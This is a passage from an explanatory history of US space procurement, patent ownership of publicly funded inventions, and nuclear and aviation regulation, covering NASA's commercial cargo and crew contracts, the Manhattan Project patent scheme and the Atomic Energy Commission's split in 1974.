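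The two promises failed together because much of the Shuttle's cost was fixed. Suppose that staff, launch pads and workshops cost 2,000 a year however often the Shuttle flies, and that each flight adds 20. Each flight then costs 60 at 50 flights a year (2,000/50 + 20), but 420 at five flights a year.

Cost-plus contracts suited Apollo better than the Shuttle. The government wanted to reach the Moon by a set date and was willing to pay for speed. The Shuttle was meant to fly cheaply and often, but its builders did not lose money when flights were rare and expensive. The contracts were only part of the problem, since the vehicle needed far more work between flights than NASA had expected.

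After the Shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, NASA asked Phillips to examine its management. He found that the discipline he had brought to Apollo had eroded. NASA's preference for cost-plus contracts lasted longer than that discipline. GAO's *NASA Procurement* (2007) reports that almost half of NASA's contract spending in 2002–2004 went through cost-plus-award-fee contracts, under which officials grade a company's work to decide part of its fee. GAO had classed NASA's contract management as high-risk since 1990, partly because the agency put too little emphasis on end results.

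## What changed when NASA began to buy services instead of vehicles?

From 2006, NASA paid companies to develop spacecraft that the companies would own, then bought flights on them. In the Apollo and Shuttle years, it had owned the vehicles its contractors built. The new method produced the Falcon 9 rocket for far less than NASA's own cost model predicted, and the companies paid for most overruns. It has also made NASA heavily dependent on one supplier, SpaceX.

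### The cargo programme

NASA planned to retire the Shuttle in 2010, which would leave the International Space Station about 40 tonnes short of supplies by 2015, according to GAO's *NASA* (2009). Michael Griffin, who became head of NASA in 2005, set aside $500 million over five years to help companies fill the gap. That was less than half the average cost of one Shuttle flight, so the companies would have to find much of the money themselves.

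NASA used "other transactions" instead of ordinary purchasing contracts. The 1958 law that founded the agency allows these agreements, which are exempt from most federal purchasing rules. But NASA could use them only if its main purpose was to support an industry, since buying something for itself would require a normal contract. Two companies challenged the arrangement, and GAO rejected both complaints, according to NASA's history of the programme, *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services* (Hackler, 2014). One drawback was that NASA could not give a company the equipment it needed to connect with the station, and had to lend it instead.

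NASA set few firm requirements. It asked companies to be able to deliver 8,400 kilograms of cargo a year to low Earth orbit, and let each one choose its vehicle size, number of flights and launch site. The International Space Station already had thousands of rules for visiting spacecraft. A small NASA team condensed the most important ones into about 130 pages and invited companies to propose changes. NASA was strict only about the safety of the station and its crew, and every new vehicle had to pass three rounds of safety review before it could approach.

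Twenty companies applied. NASA hired a venture capitalist, Alan Marty, to help judge their business plans. He told the engineers that a company's ability to raise money mattered even more than its technical ability. In August 2006 NASA chose two firms. SpaceX, a four-year-old company founded by Elon Musk, would receive $278 million towards its Falcon 9 rocket and Dragon capsule, and Rocketplane Kistler would receive $207 million towards a reusable rocket called the K-1.

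NASA paid these sums as the companies reached milestones. *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS) Program Lessons Learned* (Lindenmoyer, Horkachuck and colleagues, 2013), a presentation by the programme's managers and the two companies that finished it, lists all of SpaceX's milestones. SpaceX earned $23.1 million for a project management plan, $10 million for each of three rounds of private financing, and only $5 million for each of three demonstration flights. By June 2009, a year before Falcon 9 first flew, it had completed 14 of its 22 milestones and earned $234 million, or 84% of the total. If the rocket had never worked, NASA would have lost most of its money. But a young company needed cash early, and NASA did not pay more if a step cost more than SpaceX expected.

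In December 2010 NASA added $118 million of new milestones to each company's agreement, mostly for extra tests and equipment, and the programme's budget eventually rose to $788 million. Before any company had reached the station, a House Science Committee briefing paper (2011) put NASA's total spending on commercial cargo at more than $1.25 billion, including advance payments for deliveries. Lindenmoyer and colleagues credit the added tests with helping Dragon berth at its first attempt. However, fixing the price of each milestone does little to limit total spending if the buyer keeps adding milestones.

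The companies paid more than half of the development costs. SpaceX spent about $454 million alongside NASA's $396 million. Orbital Sciences, which joined later, spent $590 million alongside $425 million of public money, some of it for a launch site in Virginia.

NASA bought the deliveries separately, through a normal competition. It had planned to wait until the companies had demonstrated their vehicles, but it awarded the contracts in December 2008, before either company's new rocket had flown. SpaceX received about $1.6 billion for 12 flights and Orbital about $1.9 billion for eight, or about $133 million and $238 million per flight. Dragon reached the station in May 2012, more than two years behind its 2008 schedule. Orbital's Cygnus followed in September 2013, nearly three years after the date in the company's original agreement.

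### Why Rocketplane Kistler dropped out

The K-1 was the more advanced design in 2006. Kistler Aerospace, which began the project, had built about three quarters of the hardware by 2004. Its chief executive was George Mueller, who had run human spaceflight at NASA during Apollo. But Kistler had gone bankrupt in 2003 with more than $600 million of debt, and a new owner had bought it only weeks before the deadline for proposals. NASA knew the finances were weak. It still chose the K-1 over a better-funded but riskier design, and required the company to raise private money to meet some of the milestones.

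Rocketplane Kistler met its first two technical milestones without difficulty. It then persuaded NASA to combine two rounds of fundraising into one of $500 million, due in May 2007. Even with an extension, it had raised only $300 million by July, and NASA ended the agreement in October. NASA had paid the company $32.1 million, about 15% of the award. NASA held a new competition for the remaining money and in February 2008 awarded $170 million to Orbital, an established maker of small rockets that already had the money to finish the work.

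The company blamed NASA for its failure to find investors. NASA had not promised to buy any deliveries. In April 2007 it extended its contract with the Russian space agency by $719 million, and its station office then indicated that it might commit to only three commercial flights. The American mortgage crisis began that summer. The programme's managers later accepted part of the company's argument, since they listed a commitment to buy services among the things that make raising funds much easier. NASA awarded the two delivery contracts that might have reassured investors 14 months after it dropped the company.

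The milestones therefore limited the public loss, but NASA had asked investors to bet on a market in which it was the main customer and had not yet placed an order. Five other companies signed agreements under which NASA gave them advice but no money. According to GAO, they either gave up or made limited progress, partly because they could not attract investors.

### What the Falcon 9 comparison measured

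The best-known evidence for the new method is a comparison by NASA (2011) of what Falcon 9 should have cost. The agency used a model that estimates the cost of a new vehicle from its weight, its technical features and the record of past projects. Analysts entered SpaceX's data twice, once with settings for NASA's usual way of working and once with settings for SpaceX's. These are the results, in millions of 2010 dollars:

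| Item | NASA's approach | SpaceX's approach |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, with engines | 1,741 | 701 |
| Second stage, with engine | 651 | 343 |
| Fee | 298 | 130 |
| Programme support | 263 | 111 |
| Contingency | 741 | 262 |
| Putting the vehicle together | 282 | 111 |
| Total | 3,977 | 1,659 |

The gap between the two columns comes from assumptions about how each organisation designs, tests and manages a rocket, not from the type of contract, since both columns assume a cost-plus contract. Each total also includes one finished rocket. Without it, the development estimates are $3,584 million and $1,528 million.

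SpaceX said it had spent about $300 million on Falcon 9, plus $90 million on an earlier, smaller rocket that contributed to it, and NASA verified the figures. Actual spending was about a ninth of the first estimate and a quarter of the second. Scientific American's *NASA Figures Show That Commercial Rocket Costs Less Than Half as Much* reports that NASA staff then visited SpaceX to learn how it worked. The agency also revised its estimates. Hackler gives the full range as $443 million to about $4 billion. The lowest figure is close to what SpaceX spent, but the ninefold range for the same rocket shows that the model's estimates depend heavily on its settings.

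The comparison shows that SpaceX built the rocket for much less than anyone would have expected from NASA's experience, but it cannot show what NASA would have spent, because nobody built a Falcon 9 the traditional way and the model's database contained no commercial projects. It also covers only one company, which succeeded, and leaves out commercial failures such as the K-1, whose investors lost money.

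It also does not separate the effects of the contract from those of the company. NASA's managers noticed that SpaceX considered cost from the start of design, questioned expensive requirements and used ordinary electronics with backups instead of parts made specially for space. It built many components itself because suppliers' prices seemed too high. Williamson's defence contractors had also kept work in-house, but at the government's expense. SpaceX had to cover its own overruns, so it had a reason to compare prices. Orbital worked differently under the same kind of agreement. It relied on existing designs and outside partners, bought refurbished Russian engines and had an Italian company build its cargo module.

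### Dragon and Starliner

In September 2014 NASA gave SpaceX and Boeing fixed-price contracts to carry astronauts to the station. These were ordinary procurement contracts with many more safety requirements than the cargo agreements. Each company had to develop a capsule, fly a crewed test and then fly up to six regular missions. NASA hoped both would be ready by 2017.

| | SpaceX's Dragon | Boeing's Starliner |
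|---|---|---|
| Maximum value in 2014 | $2.6 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Test without a crew | March 2019, successful | December 2019, missed the station; repeated successfully in May 2022 |
| First flight with astronauts | May 2020 | June 2024 |
| Regular crew flights | From November 2020 | None by the end of 2025 |
| Price per seat, estimated by NASA's inspector general in 2019 | $55 million | $90 million |
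| Losses announced by the company | None | More than $2 billion by early 2025 |

Dragon had problems too. A capsule exploded during a ground test in April 2019, with nobody aboard, and SpaceX had to change part of the escape system. But Boeing's difficulties lasted much longer. On Starliner's first flight, a wrongly set clock made the capsule use so much fuel that it could not reach the station. NASA officials later said they had examined SpaceX's software more closely than Boeing's because SpaceX's methods were less familiar.

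In June 2024 Starliner carried its first astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams. Helium leaked from the propulsion system, and several thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station. NASA sent Starliner home empty in September. Wilmore and Williams, who had planned to stay about a week, returned on a Dragon in March 2025 after nine months. In February 2026 NASA classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. NASA's investigators criticised the agency's oversight and decisions as well as Boeing's hardware and testing.

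The fixed price made Boeing pay for most of this, but NASA had agreed to pay Boeing $287 million above the fixed prices for some of the later flights, partly to keep it in the programme. In a 2019 audit, the inspector general found much of that payment unnecessary. In November 2025 NASA reduced its firm order from six regular flights to four and decided that the next flight would carry only cargo.

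SpaceX and Boeing had the same customer, task and type of contract, so the contract type cannot explain why SpaceX succeeded and Boeing struggled. NASA's decision to hire both was more useful than its choice of contract. If it had chosen only Boeing, the larger and more experienced company, it would have depended on Russian capsules for years longer. The Commercial Space Federation (2026), an industry association with an interest in the subject, says that more than 75 astronauts have used the new services.

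### The Space Launch System and Orion

NASA kept the older method for its Moon missions. The Space Launch System is a giant rocket that Congress ordered in 2010, and Orion is the capsule it carries. Boeing builds the rocket's core stage and Lockheed Martin builds Orion, both on cost-plus contracts. Congress wanted the rocket ready by the end of 2016, but it first flew in November 2022, without a crew. It carried four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026.

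NASA's Space Launch System cost $20 billion before it flew, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *A 2006 NASA program shows how government can move*. NASA's inspector general estimated in 2022 that each of the first four launches would cost another $4.1 billion, including Orion and the ground equipment. That launch cost is about 30 times the average price of SpaceX's first cargo flights, but the two are hard to compare because a Falcon 9 carries supplies a few hundred kilometres up, while the Space Launch System sends people to the Moon. No company was selling that service when Congress ordered the rocket.

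Boeing is a better comparison because it worked under both types of contract at the same time. Its engineers had trouble with both Starliner and the core stage. Boeing's shareholders bore the loss of more than $2 billion on Starliner. Taxpayers paid for the problems with the core stage, and by 2018 Boeing had earned $323 million in fees on it, 90% of the amount available, although the stage was years late and its expected cost had doubled.

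SpaceX once offered to build a heavy rocket within five years for a fixed price of no more than $2.5 billion. Its proposal in SpaceNews promised a vehicle that could lift 150 tonnes, with payment only for hardware milestones. NASA did not accept, so the price was never tested, but SpaceX would probably have spent more. Starship, its later rocket of that size, did not fly until 2023, and Musk expected to spend about $2 billion on it that year alone. NASA's payments would still have been capped, as long as SpaceX could afford to continue.

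### Too few customers and too few suppliers

Buying services works best when the company can sell the same product to others. In 2014 NASA was still the only customer for deliveries to the station, but SpaceX was also launching satellites for companies and winning orders from the Pentagon, so it could spread Falcon 9's costs over many flights. Orbital had hoped to find similar customers for its new rocket, Antares, but the rocket flew only to the station. The market for astronaut capsules is even smaller. A company that loses money on one and sees few other buyers has little reason to bid again. Boeing retreated from fixed-price development after losing money on both Starliner and the KC-46 tanker.

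NASA's threat to walk away is also weaker when it needs the service. Griffin's staff thought of commercial cargo as a side bet. By 2009, with the Shuttle about to retire and NASA's replacement vehicles running late, SpaceX and Orbital were due to fly 14 of the last 19 cargo missions planned up to 2015. NASA could drop Rocketplane Kistler with little disruption in 2007 because it did not yet need the K-1. Two years later, it could not have dropped SpaceX or Orbital without leaving the station short of supplies.

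NASA tried to add a third supplier in its second round of cargo contracts, choosing Sierra Nevada alongside SpaceX and Orbital. A 2018 audit by the NASA Office of Inspector General put the contracts' combined value at up to $14 billion and found that SpaceX's average price per kilogram would rise by about half. Sierra Nevada's spaceplane, Dream Chaser, had still not flown by the end of 2025.

Having two suppliers also gives NASA less protection if both depend on the same rocket. The first stage of Northrop Grumman's Antares rocket came from Ukraine and used Russian engines. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the company could no longer get either, and from January 2024 its Cygnus cargo spacecraft flew on SpaceX's Falcon 9. For a time, a fault in Falcon 9 could have stopped both American cargo vehicles and the only working American crew capsule.

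In June 2025, during a public quarrel with President Trump, Musk said SpaceX would begin to retire its Dragon spacecraft. He withdrew the threat within hours, but NASA had no other American vehicle ready to carry its astronauts. NASA also depends on Dragon in emergencies in orbit. In 2026 it told five of the seven people on the space station to wait inside a docked Dragon as a precaution, according to CBS News' *NASA chief defends choice of all-male crew for Artemis III mission*.

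NASA could have avoided some of this by paying more to keep a second company flying. It tried this with Boeing but did not get a working alternative. Government ownership would not have guaranteed one either. NASA owned the Shuttle, and American astronauts had no other American vehicle while it was grounded after each of its two fatal accidents.

### Buying deliveries to the Moon

NASA now uses fixed prices for much of its work on the Moon. It hired SpaceX in 2021 for $2.9 billion and Blue Origin in 2023 for $3.4 billion to develop landers for astronauts. The crew of the next mission, Artemis III, is to practise docking with both. The astronauts will still leave Earth on the Space Launch System, which NASA owns, so the fixed-price landers have to work with a government rocket. NASA has said that it wants to become one of several customers for transport to the Moon, but there are few others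 so far.

Robotic deliveries to the Moon began earlier and with less at stake. In 2018 NASA chose nine companies to compete for up to $2.6 billion of work over ten years, according to Defense Daily's *NASA Selects Nine Companies To Compete For $2.6 Billion In Moon Deliveries*. Each would design its own lander, arrange the launch and carry NASA's instruments for an agreed price. NASA expected some of the missions to fail. Of the first four attempts, in 2024 and 2025, one never reached the Moon, two landed and tipped over, and only Firefly Aerospace's lander touched down upright and completed its mission. One of the original nine companies, Masten Space Systems, went bankrupt in 2022 before it could fly.

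Prices have risen since the early orders, when Astrobotic and Intuitive Machines each agreed to a delivery for just under $80 million. In June 2026 NASA ordered four more for about $590 million in total: two from Astrobotic for $297.9 million, one from Firefly for $144.2 million and one from Intuitive Machines for $148.3 million. The comparison is rough because the cargo differs from flight to flight, but companies that lost money on their first missions would probably ask for more the next time.

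NASA wants many more flights. Its administrator, Jared Isaacman, is planning a permanent Moon base and aims to send ten robotic landers a year from 2027, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Awards More CLPS Contracts*. The agency has raised the ceiling of the 2018 contracts to $4.2 billion. GovConWire reports that it has also ordered two rovers for astronauts at fixed prices, one from Astrolab for $219 million and one from Lunar Outpost for $220 million.

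On 7 November 2026 NASA announced a successor to the 2018 contracts, with a ceiling of $10 billion. Eight companies may compete for the work, according to Xinhua's *NASA selects 8 companies for new lunar cargo delivery program* (2026). Only three, Firefly, Intuitive Machines and Lockheed Martin, were among the original nine. The other five are SpaceX, Blue Origin, Northrop Grumman, Voyager Technologies and ispace-U.S. Astrobotic, which had won the largest share of the June orders, is not on the list.

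No company is guaranteed any of the $10 billion ceiling until it wins an order. At the average price of the June deliveries, $10 billion would pay for about 68 landings, or nearly seven years at ten a year. To lower prices, companies would have to build the same lander many times, but it is hard to plan a production line around orders that a competitor may win. Rocketplane Kistler's investors had a similar concern.

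Under the new contracts, NASA will be able to order a complete delivery as before, or take a company's hardware and fit it into a mission of its own, according to The Journal of Space Commerce's *NASA Outlines First Missions, Awards Rover Contracts for Permanent Moon Base*. Isaacman called the old arrangement "all or nothing", in remarks reported by Sunil (2026) in *NASA unveils $10 billion lunar contracts; Blue Origin, SpaceX among eligible companies*. He said it was acceptable for one or two missions a year, but that a larger programme needs "the flexibility to move pieces around". If NASA fits company hardware into its own missions, its engineers will have to make sure that parts from different builders work together, as they did for Apollo.

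## Who owned the inventions made with public money?

The American government had no single rule for who owned inventions made with public money. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for a limited time, in return for publishing it. The government left aircraft patents with the manufacturers but made them share those patents, and it let many wartime contractors keep the patents on their inventions. It tried to own all inventions in atomic energy, and from 1958 it claimed what NASA's contractors invented unless it chose to give up the rights. These arrangements differed mainly in how much a firm could earn by selling its invention to customers other than the government.

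| Arrangement | Who held the patent | What the inventing firm could earn from others |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft pool, 1917 | The firm | A small royalty from other members |
| Wartime "long form" contract | The contractor, if it wanted it | Ordinary commercial royalties |
| Wartime "short form" contract | Whoever the government chose | Nothing, unless the government gave it the patent |
| Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | Nobody, if the invention served only to make fissile material or weapons | Compensation set by the state |
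| NASA contracts, from 1958 | The state, unless it waived its right | Nothing without a waiver, ordinary royalties with one |

Two of the longest disputes, over the Wright brothers' aircraft patent and Enrico Fermi's patent on slow neutrons, concerned inventions that the US government needed but had not paid for.

### The aircraft pool of 1917

The Wright brothers patented their method of controlling an aircraft in flight and sued Glenn Curtiss, a rival manufacturer, for infringing the patent. A federal appeals court ruled for them in January 1914, according to ABA Journal's *Wright brothers awarded patent on flying machine*. By 1917 Orville Wright had sold his interest, and the Wright-Martin company was proposing a royalty of 5%.

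On 23 March 1917, two weeks before the United States entered the First World War, NACA suggested that the manufacturers pool their patents and that the government pay 1.25% instead. According to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*, NACA overcame their resistance by promising more orders for aircraft and engines and warning that the government could take the patents by compulsion. Wright-Martin and Curtiss agreed in June and immediately received contracts worth millions of dollars. The Manufacturers Aircraft Association, formed on 24 July to run the pool, soon held nearly 200 patents, according to *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma*. Its members licensed their patents to one another, and the owner of the Wright patent received a royalty of about 1%. On a $10,000 aircraft, that would be $100 instead of $500.

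Officials justified the patent pool by saying that patents had held the industry back. In 1917 they called enforcement of the Wright patent "injurious to the development of aircraft", and many historians have accepted this view. *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up* (Katznelson and Howells, 2015) argues that it is false. The Wrights licensed their patent early, and after winning in court they never stopped Curtiss from manufacturing. He went on to build the leading American aircraft business. According to the summary of the paper's findings in *Patent Wars Sidebar*, production, patenting and investment were all rising before 1917.

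*How the US government invented and exploited the "patent troll" hold-up myth* (Oxford University Press, 2014) argues that the government was the main buyer of aircraft and wanted the patents cheaply, so officials invented a crisis to persuade the President and Congress. The paper also notes that, in the same year as the supposed crisis, Congress treated 5% as a fair royalty on a single patent owned by an enemy.

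Curtiss's success is strong evidence that the patent did not block production. The patent may still have done harm, because a firm that stayed out of the business to avoid a royalty would not appear in these figures. The prospect of war orders was also raising output.

The law also gives the official story some support. Kreeger's *The Control of Patent Rights Resulting from Federal Research* explains that from 1910 a patent owner could claim "reasonable and entire compensation" from the government for unlicensed use but could not stop that use. In 1918 the Supreme Court held that this rule did not protect the government's contractors, and Congress did not extend it to them until July of that year. A company building aircraft for the Army in 1917 therefore had some reason to fear a lawsuit.

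Katznelson and Howells also hypothesise that the pool weakened innovation, since patenting declined and aircraft sales hardly grew over the next ten years. But the collapse of military orders after 1918 explains the poor sales at least as well. The pool lasted until 1975, so American firms designed everything from the DC-3 to the Boeing 747 while it was in force. Because they could use one another's patents cheaply, they had to make money by selling aircraft rather than collecting royalties.

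### The two wartime clauses

In 1940 Vannevar Bush's research organisation began hiring companies and universities to work on weapons. Its first contracts let the government alone decide whether to patent an invention and who would own it. Several companies refused to sign, and *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) quotes the organisation's secretary, Irvin Stewart, on why. The government was asking companies to lend it their best people, at cost, for research often close to their own. A company might spend years of its own money on a device, finish it under a government contract, and then see the government license it to a competitor.

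After long negotiations, the two sides agreed on another clause, known as the "long form" because it was wordy. It gave the contractor the first right to patent its inventions and gave the government a permanent free licence to use them for military and national defence purposes. Bush's negotiators had wanted the licence to cover every government use. If the contractor chose not to apply for a patent, the government could do so, and the contractor then received a free licence.

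The original clause, or "short form", stayed in use where the government supplied much of the equipment, staff and training. It covered the large university programmes, such as radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and rockets at the California Institute of Technology, and medical research, where many scientists already disapproved of patents. Contracts on atomic fission began with the long form, but the government switched them to the short form once a bomb looked possible.

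Large companies, including General Electric and Westinghouse, accepted state control of their atomic inventions, as did DuPont, which had refused both patents and profit. These companies had little atomic technology of their own to lose, which may be why terms that some firms had rejected in 1940 caused less trouble in atomic work. The long form mattered most to a company that brought years of its own work to a contract and expected to sell the result elsewhere.

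*America, Jump-started* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) counts 7,910 inventions and 2,637 patents reported under the organisation's contracts. Senator Harley Kilgore objected that many of the contracts turned publicly funded research into private property. In 1947 the Attorney General recommended that the government own or control all technology it had financed. Kreeger, who had edited the Attorney General's report, complained that a private owner could choose to use or suppress a publicly funded invention. The counterargument, which companies had made in 1940, is that some of the best-qualified firms would have stayed away if the state had insisted on owning everything.

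### A secret monopoly of atomic patents

In atomic energy, Bush and General Groves went much further, with Roosevelt's support. The policy was to control the project's inventions "by means of patents", according to the Manhattan District's history. Bush and Groves did not expect an enemy to respect an American patent. Wellerstein argues in *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb* that they were planning for after the war, when a scientist or company that owned a key invention might use it to influence government policy. The physicist Leo Szilard tried this during the war, using his claim to the first reactor designs to seek more say in how the project was run. Groves told him to sign over his rights or leave, and Szilard signed.

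Everyone on the Manhattan Project had to assign their inventions to the government, usually for one dollar. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, announced the requirement in a statement after Hiroshima (discussed in Picker, 2014). At Los Alamos, patent officers told the scientists to keep dated notebooks, and anyone leaving had to declare that they had no unrecorded inventions. By January 1947 the project's patent staff had logged more than 5,600 inventions and prepared about 2,100 patent applications, covering everything "from the raw ore as mined to the atomic bomb".

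The Patent Office stamped these applications secret and locked them in a vault. It could examine them only after the government declassified the contents, and a patent's term began when the office granted it. One application, for a test for corrosion in nickel, was filed in September 1945 and became a patent in 2004.

The patent applications for the atomic bomb were a security risk. WVIA's *The Rush to Patent the Atomic Bomb* (2008) notes that they explained in ordinary engineering language what the project otherwise hid behind code names and divided among separate groups. An outsider who applied for a patent in the same field was told it was now secret, which hinted at the government's interest. No spy seems to have filed an application to look for this hint. Wellerstein told WVIA that, as far as he could tell, the patents had basically no effect on history. In *Patenting the bomb* (2008),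 he calls the scheme an improvised attempt at legal control when the bomb was new and almost unregulated.

Congress soon imposed stronger controls through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which banned patents on inventions useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons. It also let the new Atomic Energy Commission buy or take existing patents on such inventions, with a board to set the compensation. Critics called these clauses the "Soviet" part of the law. The clauses probably discouraged little private investment at first, because companies could not own reactors anyway.

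The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 narrowed the ban on patents to inventions useful solely in atomic weapons. It also let the Atomic Energy Commission require owners of important patents to license them, because only a few contractors had enough access to secret information to compete. The government then declassified many wartime patent applications. Fermi and Szilard's main reactor patent, filed in December 1944, was granted in May 1955.

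### The price of slow neutrons

Fermi's group in Rome discovered in 1934 that neutrons slowed by a substance such as paraffin are much more likely to react with atoms. They patented the process, receiving the American patent on 2 July 1940. Reactors like the one Fermi built at Chicago depend on slow neutrons, so the Manhattan Project was using an invention that its scientists had made before they worked for the US government. Its officials promised to pay later for such patents.

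*For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay* (Turchetti, 2006) follows the negotiations over the patent. In 1944 Fermi would have accepted about $450,000. The group's business agent, Gabriello Giannini, needed to know why the patent had become so valuable, but Fermi could not tell him without breaking the Espionage Act. In October 1945 Bush and Giannini agreed on about $900,000. Before anyone paid, the 1946 Act passed the matter to the Commission, which did not set out its claims procedure until June 1948.

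Giannini then asked for $1 million plus $100,000 a year until the patent expired in 1957, or $1.9 million in all. The Commission's lawyer replied that the process was not essential to making fissile material. He also argued that the peace treaty with Italy ruled out claims by the inventors who were still Italian citizens, and that Fermi could not claim while he sat on the Commission's advisory committee. In August 1950 Giannini sued for $10 million, mostly to attract attention. Within a month one of the inventors, Bruno Pontecorvo, fled to the Soviet Union, and the others wanted to settle for almost any amount. The Commission paid $300,000 in 1953, which left each inventor about $28,000 after tax.

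Apart from this, the Commission compensated only the inventors of the plutonium process, paying them $100,000 each. Turchetti argues that the monopoly mainly benefited large contractors such as General Electric and Westinghouse, which could use scientists' inventions cheaply. He estimates that the Commission's payments came to 0.005% of revenue from nuclear sales abroad, while prewar contracts had given inventors at least 5%.

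That comparison exaggerates what Fermi's group lost. Their patent was due to expire in 1957, six years before a utility ordered the first large American reactor without government aid, so they could never have collected 5% from the commercial industry. Still, because of the delay, they received only a third of what Bush had agreed to. An inventor with a private patent could not count on the state to pay promptly once it was already using the invention.

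### Secrecy as a separate control

Secrecy orders limit private use in a different way, by hiding inventions that patents would make public and leaving their ownership unsettled or worthless while the orders last. A law that took effect in July 1940 let the Patent Office impose these orders on private inventors as well as government contractors. The office issued more than 11,000 during the war, on subjects from radar to synthetic materials, and lifted most of them when the war ended. Later inventors were slower to cite the patents that had stayed secret longest, and cited them less often, which suggests that the knowledge in them spread less.

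Classification is broader still, because it covers information that nobody has tried to patent. After 1946, a company with money, engineers and a free licence to every atomic patent could still have been unable to design a reactor, because it could not see the data. The 1954 Act therefore also had to give companies access to secret data.

Secrecy also made it harder to pursue a claim against the state. The Commission's lawyer admitted that applicants for compensation were largely "working in the dark", because the government knew exactly how it used their inventions and they did not. An inventor who rejected the government's offer could go to court but might have no way to get the evidence.

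### NASA's rule and its exceptions

The law that created NASA in 1958 made inventions under the agency's contracts the property of the United States unless the head of NASA waived the right. This was close to the rule for government contracts in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, although NASA had no monopoly on spaceflight to protect. A board inside NASA considered contractors' requests for waivers. If NASA granted a waiver, the contractor kept the patent and the government kept a free licence, much as under the wartime long form.

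A company working under the long form knew before it began that it could keep what it invented, whereas under the 1958 law it had to persuade NASA to let it do so. This made a NASA contract less attractive to a firm with its own customers and its own earlier research. NASA reduced the problem by allowing companies to ask for a waiver before they signed. The problem probably mattered little for Apollo, since Moon rockets had almost no other buyers.

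The Bayh–Dole Act of 1980 let small firms, universities and other non-profit organisations keep the inventions they made with federal money, whichever agency had paid. Under the standard clause, which FindLaw reproduces, the contractor must report each invention and the government receives a permanent free licence. A presidential memorandum of 1983 extended the policy to large companies where the law allowed, but large NASA contractors still needed waivers.

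When NASA began paying for commercial cargo vehicles in 2006, it let the companies keep most of the rights to their technology, so they could sell the same rocket to other customers. But SpaceX has made little use of patents. It has said that Chinese competitors would treat them as a recipe book, so it keeps its methods secret.

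## Who regulated the new technologies, and who paid for accidents?

In the United States, federal agencies regulated all three technologies, and each agency began with a duty both to promote its industry and to keep it safe. Congress separated the two duties for nuclear power in 1974 and made safety the priority in aviation in 1996. The office that licenses rocket launches still has both duties. To cover accidents, Congress required companies to buy insurance and passed much of the remaining risk to other firms, the state or the victims.

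### The Atomic Energy Commission and Fermi 1

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for reactor safety while it was also helping companies to build reactors, and within three years Congress had relieved reactor owners of most of the financial risk of a large accident. In 1953, as Holl and colleagues recount, President Eisenhower's advisers had instead expected state authorities to take "increasing responsibility" for safety and the owners to bear the financial risk.

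The conflict became public over Fermi 1. In January 1956 a group led by Detroit Edison asked for permission to build the reactor about 30 miles from Detroit. It was to be a breeder, which makes more fuel than it uses, and the Commission wanted it for the demonstration programme. Engineers had little experience of breeders, and the core of the experimental one in Idaho had partly melted the previous November. In June the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, warned that it had too little information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public.

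The Commission did not publish the warning, and Congress learned of it from Thomas Murray, one of the commissioners. In August the Commission granted a construction permit anyway, reasoning that the owners could settle the open questions before they needed an operating licence. Three unions, including the United Auto Workers, challenged the permit in court. They won on appeal but lost in the Supreme Court in 1961, by seven votes to two. Justice William Douglas objected that "the momentum is on the side of the applicant" once a company had spent millions.

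Congress had already made the advisory committee permanent by law in 1957. It also required the committee to review every power reactor and publish its findings, and required a public hearing for each reactor.

The partial meltdown at Fermi 1 in October 1966 began when a loose metal plate blocked the coolant. The builders had added the plate late in construction as a safety measure. The accident supported the committee's view that nobody yet understood the design well enough, but it did not show that Detroit had been at risk, because no dangerous amount of radiation escaped. Gillespie and colleagues conclude from the licensing of the early demonstration plants that the Commission was torn between its two roles.

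### Calvert Cliffs and the split of 1974

The Commission lost a more important case on 23 July 1971. It had held that it was responsible only for radiation hazards. Local opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland argued that the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 also required it to consider other damage, such as the effect of the plant's hot water on Chesapeake Bay, and a federal appeals court agreed. James Schlesinger, the Commission's new chairman, wanted to change its image and chose to rewrite the licensing procedure instead of appealing. According to Holl and colleagues, the ruling made licensing more expensive and was a major cause of the backlog that followed.

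In the same year, experiments suggested that emergency cooling systems might not work as designed. These systems flood a reactor's core if it loses its normal cooling water. The Commission quickly issued interim standards, and critics challenged them in hearings that lasted a year and a half. Opposition to nuclear power had mostly been local until then, and the hearings turned reactor safety into a national issue.

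Critics had long argued that the Atomic Energy Commission could not judge the safety of reactors impartially while also promoting them. President Nixon proposed a separate regulator in 1973, and on 11 October 1974 President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act, which abolished the Commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research. The separation had begun in 1961, when the old Commission put regulation under its own director, and most of the regulatory staff later moved to the NRC.

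### Did independence raise the cost of reactors?

Some of the timing supports the claim that regulation raised the cost of reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work in January 1975, and costs rose most for the reactors that utilities finished under its rules after the Three Mile Island accident.

But costs were rising before the NRC existed. Holl and colleagues report that cost estimates were already proving too optimistic in the late 1960s, and that increasingly complex licensing was part of the reason in the early 1970s. The Calvert Cliffs ruling and the dispute over emergency cooling both took place under the dual mandate. Gillespie and colleagues find that the data cannot show how much each cause lengthened construction.

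A cleaner test would compare reactors that the old Commission regulated from start to finish with reactors that the NRC regulated from start to finish. There are none of the latter from those decades, because utilities cancelled all their later orders. Stricter rules very probably added to costs. The evidence that the regulator's independence did so is much weaker, because the old Commission would have faced the same courts, and probably the same pressure after Three Mile Island.

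### Certifying aircraft

Aviation companies asked for federal regulation because crashes frightened away customers and investors. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required the Commerce Department to encourage air travel, license pilots and certify aircraft. Certification still works in basically the same way. A manufacturer shows that a design meets the government's standards, and each aircraft then needs its own certificate confirming that it matches the design and is fit to fly.

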